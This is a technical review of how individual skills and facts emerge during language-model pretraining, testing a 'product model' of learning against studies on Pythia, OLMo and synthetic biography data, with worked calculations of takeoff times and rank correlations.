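One training run may not be typical. *PolyPythias* adds nine new runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with different starting weights and data order. Average accuracy was mostly consistent across the ten runs of each size, except for two outliers at 410 million parameters, which had sudden spikes in their loss. The runs agreed much less on individual answers. Their agreement was about 0.5 from around step 10,000 onwards, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

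Averaging the runs before fitting is therefore risky. Suppose a skill reaches half strength at step 8,000 in one run and step 16,000 in another, and each curve has a ratio of 1.6. The averaged curve has a ratio of about 2.7, which would suggest a far higher initial strength than either run had. Fitting each run separately and then averaging the midpoints and slopes avoids this error.

Some scores also fall after rising. Accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in all the *PolyPythias* sizes except the largest, especially in the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that small models lose performance late in training because their internal vectors have too few dimensions for the vocabulary they must predict. Chang and colleagues found many single tokens that a model predicted well, then badly, then well again. Higher surprisal on one token doesn't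 necessarily mean that the model got worse, since its predicted probabilities may have improved overall.

A rising sigmoid can't represent a fall, so a least-squares fit lowers the ceiling, which also moves the midpoint. In the product model, a skill that starts between 0 and *S* can only grow, so a real decline in its strength means that the skills interfere with one another or that something outside the model is causing the decline.

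The point at which a score gets halfway to its best value can mislead even when no sigmoid is fitted. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that seemed to be among the earliest learned although they were very unlikely in their contexts. For 96 per cent of these tokens, the model's predictions never improved on random guessing by more than 5 per cent. Their scores got halfway to their best values early, but those values were hardly better than chance. Reporting the fitted floor and ceiling along with the midpoint would reveal such cases.

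### Smooth averages of abrupt skills

If many skills each rise abruptly, their average is roughly the share of skills that have already risen, so its shape depends on how the rises are spread over time. Suppose the midpoints of many skills are evenly spaced on a log axis between 1 and 100 billion tokens, and each skill has a ratio of 1.6. The average then takes about 40 times as many tokens to reach 90 per cent as to reach 10 per cent. In log time, it is nearly a straight line with rounded ends, but a suitable log-time sigmoid stays within about 6 percentage points of it.

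*EdgeBench* (2026), which studies AI agents learning in an environment rather than models in training, found that the curves for individual tasks were irregular, but a log-time sigmoid fitted the average of 134 tasks almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.998). The BLiMP score is also an average, over 67 grammatical phenomena, so its slope depends both on how quickly a model learns each phenomenon and on how far apart in training it learns them.

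## How far the predictions match language models

The product model predicts the order and timing of skills as well as the shape of their curves. More frequent skills should emerge first, and a skill's takeoff time should be inversely proportional to its frequency. Learning one skill should not affect another, and the order should be the same whether training time, data or model size grows. To test the predictions about frequency, researchers must count how often each skill occurs in the training text, which they have so far done mainly for words and facts.

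### Frequent skills first

Word learning broadly fits the first claim. Word frequency accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation in when Chang and Bergen's models learned each word, although Ficarra and colleagues showed that such figures depend heavily on the measure used.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares how often facts occur in the training text with whether a model can recall them at six checkpoints. From early in training, the model recalled frequent facts more often than rare ones, and the link grew stronger as training continued. The product model predicts such a link because at any moment it has learned only the skills above a certain frequency.

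*LMEnt* (2025) examines timing more directly by testing a one-billion-parameter model on factual questions every 20,000 steps and counting how often each fact's subject and answer appeared together in the training text between tests. The model kept learning facts throughout training, and learned the highest share in the last 20,000 steps. It also forgot facts it had known at the previous test, which cannot happen in the product model. Other facts may have interfered, or a weakly learned fact may pass one test and fail the next by chance.

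Some more abstract concepts are clear exceptions. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) examines when models learn to recognise a quality of a text from its name alone, and compares this with how often the words in the name occur in Dolma, a large open training corpus. Models learned "active voice" much later than its frequency predicts, and "modularize longer proofs with explicit lemmas" much earlier. But "active" and "voice" mostly occur in text unrelated to grammar, so their frequency is a poor guide to how many examples use the skill.

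### An order that different models share

Liu and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on the order in which skills emerge, although they did not measure frequency. They recorded when each model first passed 80 per cent accuracy on each of 91 tasks (53 simple and 38 composite) during the first trillion tokens of training, or the first 300 billion for the Pythia models. They then compared the orders for each pair of models by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

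The average correlation was 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. The paper describes nine models from four families, which make 36 pairs, the number used in the appendix's checks. The table of correlations includes a tenth model, Pythia 2.8B, which brings the total to 45.

| A task counts as learned at | Pairs | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accuracy | 45 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
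| 50% accuracy | 36 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 36 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the model's own best score | 36 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 36 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The agreement drops sharply in the last two rows, where the threshold depends on each model's best score. Liu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can pass such a threshold early without being able to do the task. For example, if the threshold is half the best score, a model that peaks at 10 per cent accuracy passes it at 5 per cent. A fixed threshold is also closer to the product model, in which a skill must reach the same target in every model.

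Fixed thresholds also have a weakness. The team ranked all the tasks that a model never learned as tied for last. Suppose two models learn the same 50 of 100 tasks, in unrelated orders, and never learn the other 50. Their rank correlation is then 0.86, only because both failed to learn the same tasks. The team doesn't report how much of the 0.81 correlation comes from such ties. Relative thresholds largely avoid them, which may be another reason why the correlation is lower with those thresholds.

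The shared order is compatible with the first claim but doesn't establish it. Amber was trained mostly on natural language and Crystal on much more code, yet their orders have a correlation of 0.87. Either frequency sets the order and both datasets rank these tasks similarly by frequency, or the order comes mostly from something else, such as how hard each task is to learn. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier's finding that scores on grammar and arithmetic rose at different times is ambiguous in the same way. Almost every sentence uses grammar and few contain a sum, but arithmetic may also be harder to learn.

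### How takeoff time depends on frequency

If takeoff time is inversely proportional to frequency, a log-log plot of takeoff time against frequency is a straight line with a slope of −1. A strong correlation doesn't show that the slope is −1, because it can occur with other slopes.

Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −0.81 in their parity networks. At that slope, a skill half as frequent takes 1.75 times as long to learn, and one a thousand times rarer takes about 270 times as long. They trained with Adam, which completely cancelled the effect of frequency in the earlier noise-free calculation, so a slope between −1 and 0 is not surprising. But they did not test whether Adam was the cause.

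*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) predicts when three small Pythia models learn facts. It counts a fact as learned once the model's preference for the right answer stays above a fixed threshold. The predictions use only statistics of single words, word pairs and word triples, which are available before training starts. For new facts, the predictions explained about 78 per cent of the variation in this preference over training, without refitting.

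The predicted learning times were less impressive. The error in the logarithm of the time was between 0.77 and 0.96, which is a factor of 2.2 to 2.6 if the logarithms are natural. Guessing the same time for every fact gave errors of 1.04, 2.20 and 0.98 in the three models. The statistics therefore reduced the error by more than half in one model, but by at most about a quarter in the other two. In the two smaller models, the best predictions relied more on longer word sequences as training went on. The product model leaves out this change because it gives each fact a single frequency.

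Using made-up facts avoids the problem of counting. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The team tested the models on each person using sentence patterns the models had never seen for that person, so a model could not succeed by memorising sentences.

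The models first learned which answers were possible. With 100 possible degree subjects, a model that has learned the list but nothing about the person has a loss of 4.6 nats on the subject. The loss then stayed at the level set by this general knowledge for a long time before the models began to learn about individuals. The length of this plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears, so the result is close to the product model's prediction. However, this result compares separate training runs in which everyone was equally common, rather than common and rare facts within one run.

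### Skills that share a circuit

Within one training run, the basic product model would give each person separate factors, but Zucchet and colleagues found that learning about different people depends on a shared mechanism. To recall a person's employer, a language model has to carry information from the person's name to the position just before the answer, and it builds the attention patterns that do this during the plateau.

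The team tested this by training a reference model and saving its checkpoints. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, using the attention patterns from one checkpoint throughout. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from step 500 or 1,000 were worse than those from before training, apparently because at those steps the reference model was attending to words that indicate the type of attribute instead of to names.

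They also made some people more common than others, with frequencies proportional to *i*^(−α) for the *i*-th person. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the total number of people. This result alone doesn't show that the people share anything, because an average over independent skills also leaves its plateau once the most common skills start to improve rapidly. The experiment with supplied attention patterns is much better evidence that they do.

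A simple way to add a shared circuit to the product model is to give everyone the same first factor, *a*, and a separate second factor, *b*ᵢ. While all the strengths are small, the equations are:

d*a*/d*t* = η*S* Σ *p*ᵢ*b*ᵢ

d*b*ᵢ/d*t* = η*Sp*ᵢ*a*

The factors then grow at a rate of η*S*√(Σ*p*ᵢ²), so people who appear often speed up learning about everyone. If *N* people appear equally often, the rate is η*S*/√*N*, and quadrupling the number of people makes the plateau about twice as long. With separate pairs of factors, the plateau would be four times as long, which is closer to what Zucchet and colleagues measured. Neither version explains both results, since the plateau length favours separate factors but the supplied attention patterns favour a shared one. The comparison is rough, though, because the models were trained with a variant of Adam. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the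 plateau's length has a statistical cause, because a model must train on several biographies of the same person before it can associate the attributes with that person.

Learning one skill can also damage another. When the team finetuned a trained model on new people, its recall of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a small network without attention showed the same effect, so the damage was probably in the feedforward layers that store the facts. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped only partly. In the product model, a skill that receives no more examples keeps its strength. Finetuning is a more sudden change than any in ordinary training, but the forgetting in *LMEnt* suggests that skills may interfere with each other there too.

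The product model's skills are independent because, in the data of Nam and colleagues, each input calls on exactly one of them. Predicting a word may call on several. Suppose two skills always apply to the same examples and their functions have a correlation of *c*. With equal factors, the speed of the first is

d*R*₁/d*t* = 2η*pR*₁[(*S* − *R*₁) + *c*(*S* − *R*₂)]

If *c* is zero, the skills develop independently even if they overlap. If *c* is 0.5, the first skill initially grows 1.5 times as fast as it would alone, and this speedup disappears as the model learns the second. If *c* is −0.5, the first skill grows half as fast as it would alone until the model has learned the second, so the second looks like a prerequisite for the first. An exception to a grammatical rule might behave this way, because it pushes the answer in the opposite direction to the rule.

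### Do composite skills wait for their parts?

Liu and colleagues used their composite tasks to test for prerequisites. In 54 of 76 cases (71 per cent), the composite emerged no earlier than either of its parts, well above the one third expected if the three tasks emerged in random order. In 19 cases it came before one part, and in three it came before both. The task list has only 38 composites, and the paper doesn't explain why there are 76 cases.

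All three cases in which the composite came before both parts involve finding a first letter. The separate first-letter task gives the model a whole sentence, but many of the composites apply that step to a single word. The separate task may therefore have been harder than the step it was meant to represent.

The 71 per cent figure also overstates how often composites came after their parts. It includes composites that passed the threshold at the same checkpoint as their parts, and exact-match scoring by itself delays the point at which chained tasks pass the threshold.

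A more basic problem is that independent skills could produce the same order. "-ing" forms in capitals are much rarer than "-ing" forms overall, so this difference in frequency alone would make the composite emerge later. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare a composite with an unrelated skill of the same frequency and difficulty. They could also remove examples of one part from the training data and check whether the composite emerges later.

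Another result gives some evidence that composites depend on more than their parts. When Liu and colleagues predicted the accuracy curve of a composite from the curves of all the other tasks, the average error was between 0.07 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used only simple tasks, the error rose in every model, to between 0.19 and 0.32. Composites seem to share something that simple tasks lack, perhaps the ability to carry out one step after another. Separate factors for each skill would not produce this pattern unless the composites also happened to have similar frequencies.

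### Time, data and model size

Michaud and colleagues looked for separate skills in the predictions of single tokens. They ran Pythia models of different sizes on about ten million tokens of text and plotted the loss on each token against model size. The loss on some tokens fell abruptly at one size, but on most it fell at several sizes, so the curves were more gradual. They call tokens with one abrupt drop monogenic and the others polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or on many.

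Gradual curves are compatible with abrupt learning if most tokens rely on several skills. But this makes abrupt learning hard to refute, since enough small jumps can add up to almost any smooth improvement. Michaud and colleagues admit that it may be simpler to treat the process as smooth. The abrupt curves are also uncertain, because each model size had only one training run and a sharp drop could be noise.

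The Pythia models also differ from parity in how losses are spread across tokens. With parity, a skill is usually either learned or not, so the losses fall into two groups. The Pythia losses don't split this way. Losses near zero are by far the most common, but most of the average comes from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits.

The team also tried to identify skills directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how similar the smallest model's gradients on them were. In one group, the tokens continued numbered sequences. If group size reflects skill frequency, the way loss falls with model size implies that group size should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The same method gave about −1.1 for parity networks, where the correct exponent was −1.4. The agreement for language is therefore weak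 evidence that skill frequencies follow a power law.

A stricter check is to compare the exponents for size and time. In the product model, an exponent of α for size implies α/(α + 1) for time. The Pythia exponent of 0.083 for size therefore implies about 0.077 for time, but Michaud and colleagues measured between 0.037 and 0.06. At the predicted exponent, doubling the training time would lower the loss by 5 per cent, but at the measured exponents it lowers the loss by 2.5 to 4 per cent. The Pythia models' changing learning rate may explain part of this gap. In the parity networks, the time exponent was higher than predicted, at 0.45 instead of 0.29. Exponents from other published studies were too inconsistent to show whether the predicted relation holds.

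The order in which skills emerge also seems to depend on model size. In Liu and colleagues' results, the order for OLMo-2 1B correlates more strongly with that for Pythia 1.4B (0.92), a model from another family trained on different data, than with that for OLMo-2 13B (0.72). If the training data alone set the order, models from the same family should agree best. But ties among the tasks a model never learns could also produce this result. If a large model learns all 100 tasks and a small one learns only the first 20, in the same order, their correlation is just 0.70. Comparing only the tasks that both models learned would show whether the order really changes.

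In the product model, size determines whether a model can learn a skill but not when the skill takes off. Zucchet and colleagues found something close to this in models with 44 to 400 million parameters, where the plateau depended more on the data than on size. However, Baherwani and colleagues saw larger Pythia models jump earlier on average. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* also reports that the learning times of facts matched better across model sizes when compared at equal loss than at equal training steps.

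The effect of data alone is hard to isolate in language models because most are trained on each piece of text only about once, so more data also means more training steps. To separate the two, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models for the same number of steps on datasets of different sizes, repeating the smaller ones, and then check which skills each model had learned.

### Fitting one skill and predicting the next

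In their most demanding test, Nam and colleagues fitted a constant on one skill and predicted when the others would emerge. They repeated the training-time version with a transformer, still on parity data, and got a similar result. None of the studies above tried this test with skills in a language model, though someone else may have. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* comes closest, because it uses a fitted formula to make predictions about new facts. However, that formula combines word statistics and contains no product of trainable factors.

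Facts of a single type, such as the capitals of countries, would be a good place to start, because they should be about equally hard to learn. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) describes most of the necessary preparation. It matches facts from an existing test to sentences in the training text, then trains several models on that text, so researchers can estimate how often and when each fact appeared during training.

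Suppose one fact takes off at step 10,000, and another is a quarter as common. The product model predicts that the second will take off at step 40,000. The slope of −0.81 from the parity networks would put it at about step 31,000. If the timing of both facts depended mainly on when the same attention circuit formed, they would take off at nearly the same time. Pythia's checkpoints are close enough together to distinguish these predictions, but a reliable result would require averaging the takeoff times of many facts at each frequency.
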